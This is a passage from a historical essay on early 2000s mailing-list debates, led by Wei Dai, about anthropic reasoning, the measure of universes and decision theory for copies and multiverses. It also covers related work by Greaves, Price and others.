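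The procedure also works for Bostrom's coin toss, in which heads produces ten people and tails produces one. Suppose each person can buy a $60 ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. SSA alone gives even odds, so the ticket is worth $50 on average and nobody should buy it. Under SIA, the odds are ten to one in favor of heads, which makes the ticket worth about $91, so everybody should buy it.

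Someone who follows Dai's procedure considers what happens if everyone buys. Ten people in the heads world gain $40 each, and the one person in the tails world loses $60. Suppose the two worlds have equal weight. If she cares about the total amount of money people have, she buys, because the $400 gain outweighs the $60 loss. If she cares about the average in each world, she declines, because a $40 gain does not make up for a $60 loss.

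In this case, the two value functions lead to the same choices as the two anthropic assumptions. She had to decide whether she values totals or averages, which is a question about what she wants, but she did not have to choose a reference class.

The procedure still needs a definition of an instance. To find itself in a simulated world, the oracle must recognise when simulated matter is running its program, and in 1999 Dai and Mallah had failed to agree on when a physical system runs a given program. But this problem is narrower than choosing a reference class, because it does not require a definition of an observer. A creature that is not answering the oracle's question does not count, even if it is conscious.

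The phrase "if every one of those instances gave that answer" poses a harder problem. A deterministic oracle gives the same answer in every world where it faces the question, so the consequences of its other possible answers would occur in a meta-universe that does not exist. Dai had raised this difficulty in 1998, when he wrote that there is no meta-universe in which you choose differently. In February 2001 he used the conditional without explaining it, whereas the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* assigns the evaluation of such conditionals to a "mathematical intuition module".

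The three steps also leave out Bayesian updating. The oracle never lowers a world's weight because of something it has learnt. If no instance in a world faces the present question, every answer leaves that world unchanged, so it doesn't affect the comparison. As with the gardener's forecast, this usually has the same effect as updating. The exception is when somebody in a world that the evidence seems to rule out is running a copy of the oracle to predict its answer, because the copy is also an instance. Dai did not comment on this in the thread, and he gave no example in which it would change a decision.

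Schmidhuber replied the next day that the proposal reminded him of Marcus Hutter's recent work on a universal theory of artificial intelligence, which combined algorithmic probability with sequential decision theory. Mallah wrote a longer reply.

### Mallah's objections

Mallah thought that Dai had not got rid of measure. He argued that any reasonable goal depends on the measure of various conscious thoughts. An oracle that promotes social welfare might, for example, maximise the number of thoughts with a happiness greater than "life sucks". Dai's oracle also needs a measure to pick out the significant instances. In the coin bet, the bettor has to know whether thoughts that begin "I saw heads" have more measure than thoughts that begin "I saw tails". Mallah divided the measure of one kind of thought by the total and called the result its effective probability, because it serves roughly as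 a probability in decision theory.

The ticket example supports him, because it relies on the two worlds having equal measure. If the tails world had ten times the measure of the heads world, the person who values totals would compare a gain of $400 with a weighted loss of $600 and would no longer buy.

Mallah conceded that Dai had a point "in a way". He distinguished anthropic reasoning, which people use to find something out, from decision theory, which they use to maximise a utility function. The reference class for anthropic reasoning may include only thoughts that involve anthropic reasoning, but a utility function can depend on every thought. If choosing A would make him more likely than choosing B to think about anthropic reasoning later, that would affect his guess about which he was going to choose, but not the choice itself, unless he particularly liked or disliked such thoughts.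 He thought part of the reference-class problem remained, since nobody can evaluate a utility function that depends on thoughts without knowing how to identify and measure conscious thoughts in a mathematical model.

He also had doubts about the oracle. If its simulations were too perfect, they would contain conscious thoughts of their own, and it might create a peculiar multiverse just to tell a customer whether to buy one can of vegetables or two. He was glad that Dai had written "approximate", because he took Gödel's theorem to imply that the oracle could never exactly model a system containing itself.

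Dai answered on 17 February that one can care about any property of the entire structure of computation. An agent may ignore the difference between conscious and unconscious computations, or value thoughts in an emulated world differently from thoughts at its own level of reality. Dai would not call either goal unreasonable, since neither is ill-defined, contradictory or obviously self-defeating. The emulation example counts against Mallah's claim about goals, because a function of the measure of conscious thoughts cannot separate emulated thoughts from real ones. Dai expected that distinction to be common, because caring about emulated thoughts as if they were real is unlikely to be adaptive. As for the accidental multiverse, he said the oracle was only an illustration, but its builders could program it to disregard thoughts inside its own computations. That would be a value judgement, which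 nobody could challenge on purely objective grounds.

On Dai's minimal standard of reasonableness, this is a good answer to Mallah's account of goals, but it does not address the point about effective probability. Dai quoted that passage but responded only to the remark after it, in which Mallah had separated anthropic reasoning from decision theory. Dai said that anthropic reasoning cannot exist apart from a decision theory, because nothing else constrains it: "You might as well believe anything if it has no effect on your actions."

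The same claim came up years later on LessWrong, in *Anthropic reasoning can’t exist apart from a decision theory, otherwise*. One participant, apparently Dai, wrote that Bayesian updating is appropriate only under certain conditions, which do not hold when people are uncertain about their own place in the world. Someone replied that updating constrains beliefs anyway, and that nobody needs to derive it from decisions that seem reasonable. That is a fair objection to the claim that only such decisions constrain beliefs. But it does not help resolve the dispute about observers, because someone who accepts SIA and someone who rejects it can both update by Bayes' theorem and still disagree.

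In the same exchange, the first writer said that he had originally studied decision theory because of anthropic reasoning, not "super-AIs". If the writer was Dai, as the context suggests, this is direct evidence that the list's debates about observers led him to the subject.

### Alice and Bob

Dai returned to the attack on 28 February, the date that the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* gives for a message called "another anthropic reasoning paradox". In the thought experiment that Dai described, two strangers called Alice and Bob are under temporary amnesia in identical virtual environments. Each has three buttons and hears these rules:

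- Whoever pushes button 1 loses $9.
- If Alice pushes button 2, she wins $10.
- If Bob pushes button 2, he loses $10.

Dai assumed everyone would agree that both people should push button 2. For someone equally likely to be either person, button 2 is worth nothing on average and button 1 costs $9.

He then supposed that Alice's and Bob's minds run on different hardware, so that Bob's has a much higher measure, as UDASSA allows. If Alice and Bob treat measure as the probability of being someone, each will think "I am probably Bob", with some probability p. The expected value of button 2 is then 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p dollars, which is worse than a loss of $9 once p exceeds 95 per cent, or once Bob's measure is more than 19 times Alice's. At 99 to 1, button 2 has an expected loss of $9.80, so they both push button 1.

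In a second round, the experimenters swap the hardware and reverse the payoffs of button 2, so that Bob would now win $10 and Alice would lose $10. Each participant thinks "I am probably Alice" and pushes button 1 again. After two rounds, each has lost $18. If both had pushed button 2 each time, Alice would have won $10 and then lost it, Bob would have lost $10 and then won it back, and both would have broken even.

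Mallah replied on 1 March that this was not a paradox. If the participants knew about the exchange in advance, they would probably not push button 1 in the first round. Each would reason that he was probably Bob, but that most of Bob's measure was about to disappear and Alice would take his place. What matters, Mallah argued, is how much measure each person has at the end. He gave the value of pushing button 2 in the first round as

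(−10) × (final measure of Bob) + 10 × (final measure of Alice).

If the final measures are 1 for Bob and 99 for Alice, this comes to +980, whereas button 1 scores −900. In the second round, button 2 scores −980 and button 1 still scores −900, so the participants should switch to button 1. Alice then finishes $1 ahead and Bob $19 behind. This avoids the result Dai complained about, which was worse for both of them than an available alternative. But Bob does badly because Mallah's rule gives almost no weight to his money.

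Mallah added that more selfish participants might push button 1 both times, much as both players might defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by defecting, or acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. He thought participants would make such selfish choices only if Alice and Bob did not care about each other, did not expect to interact again and did not fear for their reputations. He saw this as an ordinary problem in game theory, which people with normal memories and equal measures can also face.

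The comparison is fair, but it does not fully resolve the difficulty. In a normal prisoner's dilemma, each player knows who he is and gains at the other's expense, whereas Alice and Bob do not know who they are and reason in the same way from the same information. The procedure Dai had described two weeks earlier would have them choose a button for both. In each round, button 2 takes $10 from one and gives it to the other, while button 1 costs them $18 in total. They should therefore push button 2 both times, unless their value function already favours the person with more measure.

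This treats Alice and Bob as two instances of one decision procedure, which members of the list disputed. George Levy argued that erasing their memories had reduced each of them to a bare "I", making them identical. Mallah answered that an evil Bob who likes to smoke and a good Alice who likes to play with a yo-yo would keep those traits even if they could not remember them. If such traits affect which button a person pushes, Alice's choice does not determine Bob's.

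### A bet in two universes

In both exchanges Mallah used measure as a weight that any sensible agent has to respect. In *relevance of the real measure*, posted on 20 December 2001, Dai (2001) asked why an agent should respect it. Suppose only two universes are logically possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Both are deterministic, and they have the same history until time T, when an experiment gives result *a* in A and result *b* in B. Before T, you may bet $10 at even odds that the result will be *a*.

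The standard calculation tells you to accept:

0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × (−$10) = +$8.

But this assumes that you care about the universes in proportion to their measures. Somebody who cares only about B would calculate

0 × $10 + 1 × (−$10) = −$10

and refuse. Dai thought one could rationally refuse even if A had measure 1 and B had measure 0. Universe B would then not be real, whatever that means, but it would still have "some sort of platonic existence", and a person could care about what happens in it.

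He anticipated the reply that most people behave roughly as if they use the real measure. He pointed out that saying "most" already requires a measure for counting people. Universe B might be full of people who care only about B.

Dai had a practical reason to ask, since he and Schmidhuber had been arguing about the correct measure. Schmidhuber's candidate, the Speed Prior, gives less weight to universes that take longer to compute. Dai wrote that if people's utility functions can ignore the real measure, it is unclear what the argument was about.

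Finney replied that measure is more than an abstract number attached to a universe. He argued that an all-universes theory consists of a model of which universes exist and a rule that connects them with experience. Under this rule, if a physical system matches your mental state, the probability that you will experience what happens to that system is proportional to its measure. Without this rule, the theory could not explain anything. So in Dai's example, you have to accept that you will probably experience *a*.

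Finney compared the B-only agent with a gambler in a single universe who has a 90 per cent chance of one outcome and a 10 per cent chance of another, but cares only about what happens if the unlikely one occurs. The gambler may be rational "in a certain sense", but his policy will have bad consequences in practice.

Dai responded that utility functions should concern external reality, because otherwise everyone would endlessly re-run simulations of their favourite experiences. Finney thought there might be good reasons not to do that, such as vulnerability to unexpected threats, but that nobody could rule it out in advance as the best course. Dai answered that on this view the only reason to do anything else would be to fit in more re-runs later. He thought this might be the best life for some people but couldn't be the best for everyone. He added that people care about plenty of things they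 will never observe. For example, some write wills and set up foundations.

### What evolution can and cannot settle

Dai also argued that the gambler and the B-only agent differ in an important way. In a single universe, evolution would eliminate the gambler's utility function, because he would not survive for long. In a multiverse, the B-only agent survives and does very well in the universes he cares about. A conventional agent does poorly in those universes but well in the ones he himself cares about. Each succeeds by his own standards, a symmetry that does not exist in a single universe.

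Suppose a person faces ten such experiments in a row, each with a measure of 0.9 for one result and 0.1 for the other, and bets $10 on the low-measure result every time. In a single universe with those probabilities, he should expect to lose about $80. If all outcomes occur, there is also a universe where he wins every bet and gains $100, while his neighbour, who made the conventional bets, loses $100. That universe has only one ten-billionth of the total measure, but calling his success negligible for that reason assumes that measure determines how much a universe matters.

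Finney accepted that there was some symmetry but thought the meaning of measure broke it, because each of us is more likely to encounter high-measure worlds and effectively cannot observe low-measure ones. To show that measure cannot be an arbitrary label, he imagined a programmer running computer simulations of two worlds with conscious inhabitants. Labeling one world 0.9 and the other 0.1 would make no difference to anybody's life. If the programmer ran one world nine times as often, one might plausibly suppose that the inhabitants were more likely to experience that world. But Finney did not think duplication explained much, since the assumptions it requires seemed to him as arbitrary as stipulating that measure behaves like subjective probability.

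Dai replied that the inhabitants would not notice the extra runs either, and that it was still not obvious why running a world nine times as often should make them care nine times as much about it.

In the same message he proposed an alternative to what he called the list's "standard model", which holds that all possible universes exist and that an objectively true measure applies to them. His alternative kept all possible universes but dropped the objective measure. A measure would enter only through an agent's utility function, as an arbitrary and subjective choice of how much to care about each universe. This is a caring measure, an idea Dai returned to in a LessWrong post of December 2009. The purpose of a theory of everything would then be to work out how agents should behave, given the measures they adopt. Someone who adopts the Speed Prior, for example, should act as if large-scale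 quantum computation were impossible.

Such a person can accept that large quantum computers exist in some universes, as the all-universes hypothesis implies. But if those universes take very long to compute, the Speed Prior gives them so little weight that almost nothing in them can affect her choices. Her choices would look the same as those of someone who thinks quantum computers are physically impossible. Similarly, in Dai's bet, one person may believe that A has a probability of 0.9 and value a dollar equally in either universe, while another may believe that A and B both exist and care nine times as much about A. Both give a dollar in A nine times the weight of a dollar in B, so they accept and refuse the same bets.

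For this reason, no pattern of choices could have decided between Finney and Dai. Dai's argument does show that a measure has no consequences for action until someone connects it with what an agent values. The B-only agent can accept Finney's link between measure and experience, agree that he will probably see *a*, and still bet on *b*, because he does not care about his own future experiences. Finney replied that you care about a universe because you live in it and "can't just choose whatever reality you like". That describes most people accurately, but it does not show that the B-only agent contradicts himself.

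It does not follow that there is no objective measure, and Dai offered that part as an alternative model without trying to prove it. Under this model, measure can no longer explain what people observe. The list had used it to explain why its members found themselves in an orderly universe and not among Bostrom's pink elephants, and in 1999 Dai had still defended measure as a means of explanation. If measure only expresses what a person cares about, she may ignore the elephant universes because she does not care about them, but that cannot explain why she has never seen an elephant appear. Finney had this in mind when he wrote that measure must be more than a label for the multiverse model to yield predictions.

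Dai answered that, without a decision theory, a prediction is itself just a number attached to a statement. This is somewhat persuasive as an account of how people use predictions, but less so as an account of explanation, since someone can want to know why the world is regular without having a decision to make.

The B-only agent is also in an odd position after time T. The instance in A sees result *a* and learns that he is in a universe he does not care about, so nothing that happens around him matters to him from then on. Dai's conditions for a reasonable goal allow this, which shows how permissive they are.

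Levy, who remarked that Dai had been asking for a decision theory "for a long time", suggested on 22 December that utility might be a person's own probability of existing, or perhaps his measure. Every decision would then be conditional on his survival. A man who considers only himself could buy a lottery ticket, arrange to die unless it wins, and live in leisure, since he would be alive only if he had won. If he also considers his family's measure and welfare, he should work overtime and buy life insurance. Bostrom had given a similar answer to Dai's Russian roulette puzzle in 1998.

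### Caring about quantum branches

Philosophers of physics developed a similar idea for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Quantum theory gives each branch an amplitude, and under the Born rule the squared size of this amplitude is the probability of the outcome in that branch. But if every outcome occurs, it is unclear what this number is the probability of. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that someone who is about to split and knows all the facts has nothing to be uncertain about. One of the person's future selves will see "up" and another will see "down". The person instead needs a rule for weighing the interests of these future selves, and Greaves proposed caring about each in proportion to the squared amplitude of its branch.

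In Greaves's example, if a person signs a form, her "up" successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor will receive chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither successor eats. Suppose chocolate is worth +1, hunger 0 and olives −1. With weights of 0.6 on "down" and 0.4 on "up", signing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so she should sign. Greaves explains this by saying that the signer cares more about one successor than the other. Dai's agent may similarly care more about universe A than universe B. Greaves does not cite Dai or the list, and neither text indicates that one influenced the other.

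They differ over whether the weights are arbitrary. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to prove that rationality requires the Born weights. Greaves thought their proof depended on the assumption that it makes no difference how a measuring device works. Two devices that measure the same quantity may produce different numbers of branches, so a person who cares about the number of her successors could reject that assumption. But Greaves argued that no rule based on counting branches can work, because the theory does not define how many branches there are, and that other systematic alternatives are very hard to find. She therefore accepted the Born rule as more or less basic.

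Greaves treats evolution much as Dai does. She writes that people who ignore branch weights tend to die out in high-weight branches, and that they can consistently not care about this. Dai concludes from this symmetry that the measure is a free choice, while Greaves concludes that demanding further justification goes too far, since we cannot give one for ordinary self-interest either.

Greaves also addresses Finney's worry about explanation, which Dai had left open. If a theory predicts only that everything happens, no observation can support it. Greaves suggests that a caring measure can play the role of chance here. A person's weights for her future branches fix the odds at which she will bet, and if she revises her confidence in a theory by any rule other than Bayesian updating, someone can offer her bets that together lose money in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument does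 not work against someone who never revises her confidence. It also relies on weights that come from the physical theory under test. Dai's weights come from the agent, so even if the argument succeeds, it is unclear what an observation could confirm about them.

The philosopher Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, gave the caring measure "two cheers". He agreed that it was better than an appeal to uncertainty, but denied that rationality requires anyone to adopt it. If all the branches are real, an agent can have preferences about the whole collection, and these need not be a weighted sum. Dai had told Mallah much the same thing, that one can care about any property of the entire structure of computation.

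In Price's main example, a shark bites off his leg, and surgeons offer to replace it. He then learns that they will copy his whole body, take the good leg from the copy and leave a legless twin in another ward. Most people will accept a small risk of an accident for a new leg. Price is much less willing to accept the certainty that somebody will wake up without legs, and it does not reassure him that the other ward is in a branch with very low weight. We normally discount the victim of an unlikely accident because we are confident that he will never exist. That reason does not apply in a branching world, where he does exist.

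Greaves had suggested that such cases differ from ordinary problems of fairness because all the people affected are oneself. Price answered that the only self who matters in decision theory is the one who makes the choice, and that this person can care about anybody. He also gave an example in which fairness conflicts with a standard axiom. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Under the second will, six children get more and none gets less, yet many people would think it unjust.

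Price's argument is a problem for Finney as well as for Greaves, since both want the measure itself to give people a reason to care more about some branches than others. Dai never claimed that it does. But the argument also shows a limit of his December proposal, which expresses an agent's concern as a weight for each universe. One principle Price considers is to avoid harming some of one's descendants merely to benefit others modestly. Someone who follows it might refuse both a bet that wins $11 in universe A and loses $10 in universe B, and the reverse bet, which loses $10 in A and wins $11 in B. If she values every dollar equally, no weights can account for both refusals, because the two bets together add $1 in each universe, so at least one of them has a positive value under any weights. The February oracle could represent her preference, because its value function ranks the consequences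 for all the worlds together.

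## Attempts at a formal decision theory for many universes, 2002–2003

In 2001 Dai had proposed choosing for all of one's instances at once and treating the measure over universes as part of an agent's values. This did not lead directly to a formal theory. Over the next fourteen months he argued against the self-sampling assumption (SSA), retracted the argument, and wrote a general framework in which an agent, unlike the oracle of February 2001, again has to guess which observer it is.

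Dai started from other people's work. In April 2002, he asked in *decision theory papers* (Dai 2002) who else was interested in decision theory as it relates to the all-universes hypothesis, and recommended two papers. One was Deutsch's attempt to derive the probabilities of quantum mechanics from decision theory, which Greaves later analysed. The other, by the economist Barton Lipman, was about agents without logical omniscience, who do not know everything that follows from what they know. Lipman showed that one can still describe such an agent's preferences in the usual terms of probability, utility and states of the world.

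H. J. Ruhl, another member, told Dai that he could not support the concept of a decision at all. In his view, the next state of a universe either follows from the present one by computation or depends partly on random information from outside, so a decision does not bring it about in either case. Marcus Hutter offered his own universal decision maker, which assumes only that the environment comes from a computable but unknown probability distribution. In a passage Dai quoted, Hutter added that logic plays a role in his theory only when computing resources are limited. Dai's framework of that August gave ignorance of logic a much larger role, because he thought that nobody in a multiverse could decide anything without such ignorance.

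### Four copies and a bit of pi

On 12 June Finney asked whether it is better to run a very pleasant experience twice, or to run it once along with a different, slightly less pleasant one. He had no settled preference. Two days later, Dai (2002) argued in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* that either answer can be rational and that SSA wrongly allows only one.

In his experiment, you agree to be copied. The experimenters make a copy of you, A1, then copy A1 to make A2, B1 and B2, and run all four on separate, identical computers. A1 and A2 see the millionth binary digit of pi, while B1 and B2 see the opposite digit. None of the four knows which one he is, and each has to guess the true digit. A correct guess gives A1, B1 or B2 a very pleasant experience, E1, and gives A2 a slightly less pleasant one, E2. The experimenters immediately halt anyone who guesses wrong, and halt the others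 when the experiment ends.

A1 can choose a strategy before the further copying. If everyone guesses the digit he sees, A1 and A2 are right, and the result is one E1 and one E2. If everyone guesses the opposite, B1 and B2 are right, and the result is two E1s. The value of the digit makes no difference.

Under SSA, each copy gives himself a one-in-four chance of being any of the four. The two strategies are then worth

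guess the digit shown: ¼ U(E1) + ¼ U(E2)

guess the opposite: ½ U(E1).

If E1 is worth 10 and E2 is worth 8, these come to 4.5 and 5. Guessing the opposite is better whenever E1 is worth even slightly more than E2.

Dai proposed instead that you consider yourself all four copies "simultaneously". Each strategy then produces a pair of experiences with certainty, and you compare {E1, E2} with {E1, E1}, which is essentially the oracle's procedure. Someone who likes variety among his copies might value the mixed pair at 17 and the identical pair at 14, even though he prefers E1 to E2 when he can have only one. Dai concluded that SSA is an approximation, useful when the value of a pair is close to the sum of the values of its two experiences.

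### Do the experiences of copies add up?

Finney suspected that the problem came from counting identical experiences twice, so he changed the experiment to give B2 a different experience, E1′, about as good as E1. With that change, he doubted that anyone could rationally prefer {E1, E2} to {E1, E1′}. He argued that if X and Y are independent experiences, replacing Y with something better must improve the pair. Standish agreed that the value of the pair could only be a probability-weighted sum. He thought two different experiences can be better than the same one repeated only if you still have the first when you get the second, which is not true of any of the copies.

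Dai answered on 15 June that the argument did not depend on experiences. The copies could be winning prizes for the original, who prefers a television to a stereo but would rather have one of each than two televisions. This meets Standish's objection, since one person ends up with both prizes. Dai also saw no reason why experiences could not have diminishing marginal utility for a group of copies, with each further experience of the same kind worth less. He added that decision theory has a history of dropping unnecessary constraints. Its earliest versions maximised expected money, until theorists accepted that utility need not be proportional to money.

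Finney replied that in a single universe, it seems irrational to prefer a 50–50 chance of E1 or E2 to the certainty of E1. If the universe instead splits and both outcomes occur, he argued, the people in each branch have the same information as before, so their preferences should not change. If somebody duplicates a person inside one universe, it should not matter whether the rest of the universe splits as well. If he ate twenty apples in one universe, he would be sick of them by the twentieth, but in twenty separate universes he would do best to eat an apple in every one.

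Dai accepted the claim about a single universe. Anyone who preferred the gamble to E1 could toss a mental coin, so that person would not really prefer E1 to E2. But Dai rejected the next stage. He argued that we can learn about other branches from a theory, even though we cannot sense them, and that this can change what we value in our own branch. This seems right, since people's preferences often depend on things they know about only indirectly. Finney's apple example shows that one common reason for diminishing utility, the effect of one helping on the enjoyment of the next, does not apply across separate universes, but it does not rule out other reasons.

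Dai also made an evolutionary argument that copies who seek different experiences collectively acquire more knowledge and skills than copies who are content with the same ones, which gives them a competitive advantage. He conceded to Finney that this works only for copies who share a universe. The underlying question was still open in November 2009, when Dai observed in a post, *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, that people's intuitions about identical copies do not extend fully to quantum branches, and extend even less to other possible worlds. He said he had no good idea how to explain the difference.

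### The retraction

At the end of his 27 June message, Dai withdrew the claim that had started the thread, that SSA was incorrect. He now thought he had been using it incorrectly. On 15 July he explained that he had forgotten to use game theory, which the case requires because several people are making decisions that affect one another, even if they are copies with the same preferences.

He gave a simpler example with two copies, A and B, who choose on behalf of the original, S, without knowing which copy they are. They care about S much as a brother would. Each picks option 1 or option 2:

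| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's choice wins S | a good television | a worse television |
| B's choice wins S | a stereo | a good television |

If he could have only one prize, S would rather have even the worse television than the stereo. A copy who values each prize separately will therefore choose option 2. But S prefers a good television with a stereo to any two televisions, and he gets that if both copies choose option 1.

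Dai said the correct method is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose S values the good television and stereo together at 10, the worse television and stereo at 8, two good televisions at 7, and one television of each kind at 6. If you expect the other copy to choose option 1, choosing it too gives S a value of 10. Choosing option 2 gives 8 if you are A and 7 if you are B, an average of 7.5. Both choosing option 1 is therefore an equilibrium. With other values, both choosing option 2 may also be an equilibrium, but Dai said the copies could coordinate on the better one.

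Here game theory and the idea of being both copies at once lead to the same choice. Dai thought they lead to different choices when the players want different things, and that game theory is right in those cases. His example was the "Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma". Two prisoners each get one year if both cooperate and five if both defect. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. Neither remembers which prisoner he is. If you consider yourself both of them, you cooperate, which Dai said "contradicts our intuition". With SSA and game theory, you expect the other to cooperate, see that defecting would cut your sentence from a year to three months, and defect.

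Dai had reversed himself. The February 2001 procedure evaluated each answer by what would happen if every instance gave it, and he now rejected that approach because it recommended cooperating. His new position also revives his paradox about Alice and Bob, the two amnesiacs with the three buttons. Alice's payoff does not depend on what Bob does, so adding game theory changes nothing, and both would still push the button that costs them $9.

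### Finney's message of 17 July

Finney didn't understand why the amnesia was needed. Since the prisoners' situations are symmetrical, he didn't see why it should matter whether a player knows which one he is. Dai answered that it shouldn't, and that this was his point. A player who considers himself both prisoners only when he has forgotten which one he is will cooperate with amnesia and defect without it.

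Finney also asked whether the prisoner's dilemma might divide causal from evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about, while evidential decision theory ranks them by how good the outcome is likely to be if one performs the act, whether or not the act causes it. An evidentialist might cooperate because his own cooperation makes it more likely that a similar player does too, which is close to the writer Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality". Dai thought the issues were separate, since the dispute between the two theories concerns one agent and the prisoner's dilemma concerns two. But he said he was beginning to doubt causal decision theory and referred Finney to a paper by Price.

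That evening Finney made his objection to the game theory precise. Suppose A and B are deterministic programs that get any randomness they need from an internal pseudo-random number generator, and that the copying duplicates the generator's state too. A and B then carry out the same calculation step by step. Looking for a Nash equilibrium requires supposing that the other player might choose differently, which is physically impossible here. The other player has no more freedom to differ, Finney wrote, than "an image in a mirror". The game has only two possible outcomes instead of four, and mutual cooperation is the better one.

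He then applied the idea to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. In the standard version, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both. A causal decision theorist usually takes both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both always adds $1,000.

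Finney imagined that the predictor runs the subject as a program until it chooses, rewinds it, fills the boxes accordingly and runs it again. The subject faces the same choice twice, and his decision in the first run causes the money to be there. Since he cannot tell which run he is in, he can assign at least a 50 per cent chance that his choice has that effect. Finney thought this might justify taking only the closed box, even by causal reasoning.

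Dai replied on 18 July that Finney was probably right that identical deterministic computations do not need game theory and that each should consider itself to be both. He therefore rejected the 50 per cent figure. A subject who is both runs can be certain that his decision affects the money, and Dai asked how else one could calculate the value of taking only the closed box. If the subject instead thinks he is in one run or the other, he has to assume something about the choice in the other run before he can work out his payoff, and that choice is always the same as his own. Dai did not concede the point for the amnesiac prisoners, who are different people.

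The *Timeline of decision theory* records Dai's later judgement that Finney's message came "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT" (timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in a 2010 paper). Dai also recalled that neither he nor Finney had followed up the exchange, and that he had forgotten the message until he came across it again. He guessed that it must have influenced his thinking once Yudkowsky began to discuss similar ideas. His guess is weak evidence of influence. The exchange is better evidence of the list's progress by July 2002, when two members agreed that a program should choose as if it controlled every run of itself.

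### The framework of August 2002

Dai had also persuaded Finney to read *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* by the philosopher James Joyce. Finney wrote that he had first thought the subject trivial, since one just picks the best outcome, but now saw that its purpose was to justify such reasoning from more elementary axioms about rationality.

Dai's own extension of Joyce's theory, "a framework for multiverse decision theory", followed on 11 August, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. He said it had to be more complex than Joyce's because the agent lacks logical omniscience, an idea he took from Lipman, and does not know which universe or observer-moment it is in. He also brought in the idea of equilibrium, because the observer-moments the agent might be at can have different utility functions.

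To test a strategy *a* from the set A of available strategies, the agent needs the following:

- S, a set of full descriptions of the multiverse. Exactly one is true. The others may be false or even self-contradictory.
- P(s), the agent's probability that description s is true, assuming that all the observer-moments it might be at choose *a*.
- M_s, the observer-moments it might be at if s is true, with a probability Pm_s(m) of being at each.
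- C_s, the possible consequence functions, each with a probability Pc_s(c). A consequence function gives the description s′ that would hold if observer-moment m chose another strategy *a′* while all the others kept to *a*. It also gives m′, the counterpart of m in that description.
- u_s(m), the utility of s being true for someone who is at m.

The expected utility of choosing *a′* is then

Σ u_s′(m′) × Pc_s(c) × Pm_s(m) × P(s),

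with the sum running over every s, m and c. If no alternative scores higher than *a* itself, *a* is an equilibrium.

The amnesiac prisoners problem is a simple test case. Suppose there is one possible description, the agent is equally likely to be either prisoner, and each year in prison reduces utility by one unit. If everyone cooperates, continuing to cooperate scores −1 and defecting alone scores −0.25, so cooperation fails. If everyone defects, continuing to defect scores −5 and cooperating alone scores −10, so defection passes. Dai had defended this answer in July.

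The framework fits Finney's identical programs less well. Its consequence function supposes that one observer-moment switches strategy while the others do not, but Dai had agreed less than four weeks earlier that identical deterministic computations cannot differ in this way. Treating all the identical runs as a single observer-moment, as Dai's 1998 scheme did by describing observer-moments as strings of bits, would make them all switch together. But counting the runs separately leads back to the analysis that Finney had criticised.

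### Why a decision requires ignorance of logic

S includes inconsistent descriptions to deal with a problem peculiar to the all-universes hypothesis. In ordinary decision theory, an agent can know all of logic and still not know whether it will rain, because both possibilities are consistent. But if the multiverse consists of all logically consistent universes, logic alone determines what it contains, including everything that each agent does in each universe. A logically omniscient agent would know the one true description of the multiverse and would recognise any description in which it acts otherwise as a contradiction, so it would have no alternatives to compare. Dai concluded that no decision is possible in that case, so a multiverse decision theory has to assume that agents do not know all logical truths.

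An agent that has not worked out what it will do can still regard several descriptions as possible. This partly answers Ruhl, and also Dai's own worry of 1998 that there is no "meta-universe" in which you choose differently. The agent only needs to be unable to rule out such a meta-universe, whether or not one exists. It remains unclear how the agent should judge the consequences of an act that it will not perform. The framework uses consequence functions for this, but Dai left open where they come from.

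Dai also left several other parts open. A full description of the multiverse might be infinitely long, so he suggested using finite descriptions of the parts that matter to the decision. If the multiverse is Tegmark's, each description is a combination of mathematical statements, and the agent must assign probabilities to these even though nobody can hope to prove or disprove most of them. Dai noted that people already do this informally, as when computer scientists bet on open problems, but he knew of no method for doing it optimally.

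Assigning a probability to being at an observer-moment brought back the list's old disputes about whether running an experience twice doubles its measure, or whether a larger computer generates more of it. Dai observed that this probability is interchangeable with utility. An observer-moment with a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 30 adds as much to the sum as one with a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 10, so one cannot settle either number without the other. This applies the December 2001 argument about caring for universes to observers.

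### The presumptuous philosopher

Two days after posting the framework, Dai turned to a thought experiment that Bostrom had devised against the self-indication assumption (SIA). In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2, that seem about equally plausible. The cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers if T1 is true and a trillion trillion trillion if T2 is true. The physicists are planning a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. T2 implies a trillion times as many observers, so by SIA, the physicists' own existence already makes T2 about a trillion times more likely than T1.

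Even if the physicists ran the experiment and got a result a billion times more likely under T1 than under T2, the philosopher would remain confident in T2, because the odds would still favour it by a thousand to one. Dai had reason to take the case seriously, because his own 1999 version of SIA has the same consequence whenever all observers have equal measure.

His message of August 2002 treated the case as a problem of making decisions without knowing which observer-moment one is at. Because probability and utility are interchangeable, a bet can reflect what someone cares about as well as what they believe. Suppose every observer in either cosmos may stake $1,000 to win $1 if T2 is true. The philosopher accepts. So does a person who considers the theories equally likely and cares about everyone's total winnings, since the winners under T2 would outnumber the losers under T1 by a trillion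 to one. A person with the same beliefs who cares about average winnings refuses. The bet looks less presumptuous when it expresses a concern for totals, because nobody has to claim to know the result of the experiment in advance. But the framework does not require this reading. Dai had said that anthropic reasoning would enter through the probabilities of the descriptions, so a believer in SIA could still put the factor of a trillion there. He returned to the case in 2009 with an answer from updateless decision theory.

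### Whether other worlds should change a decision

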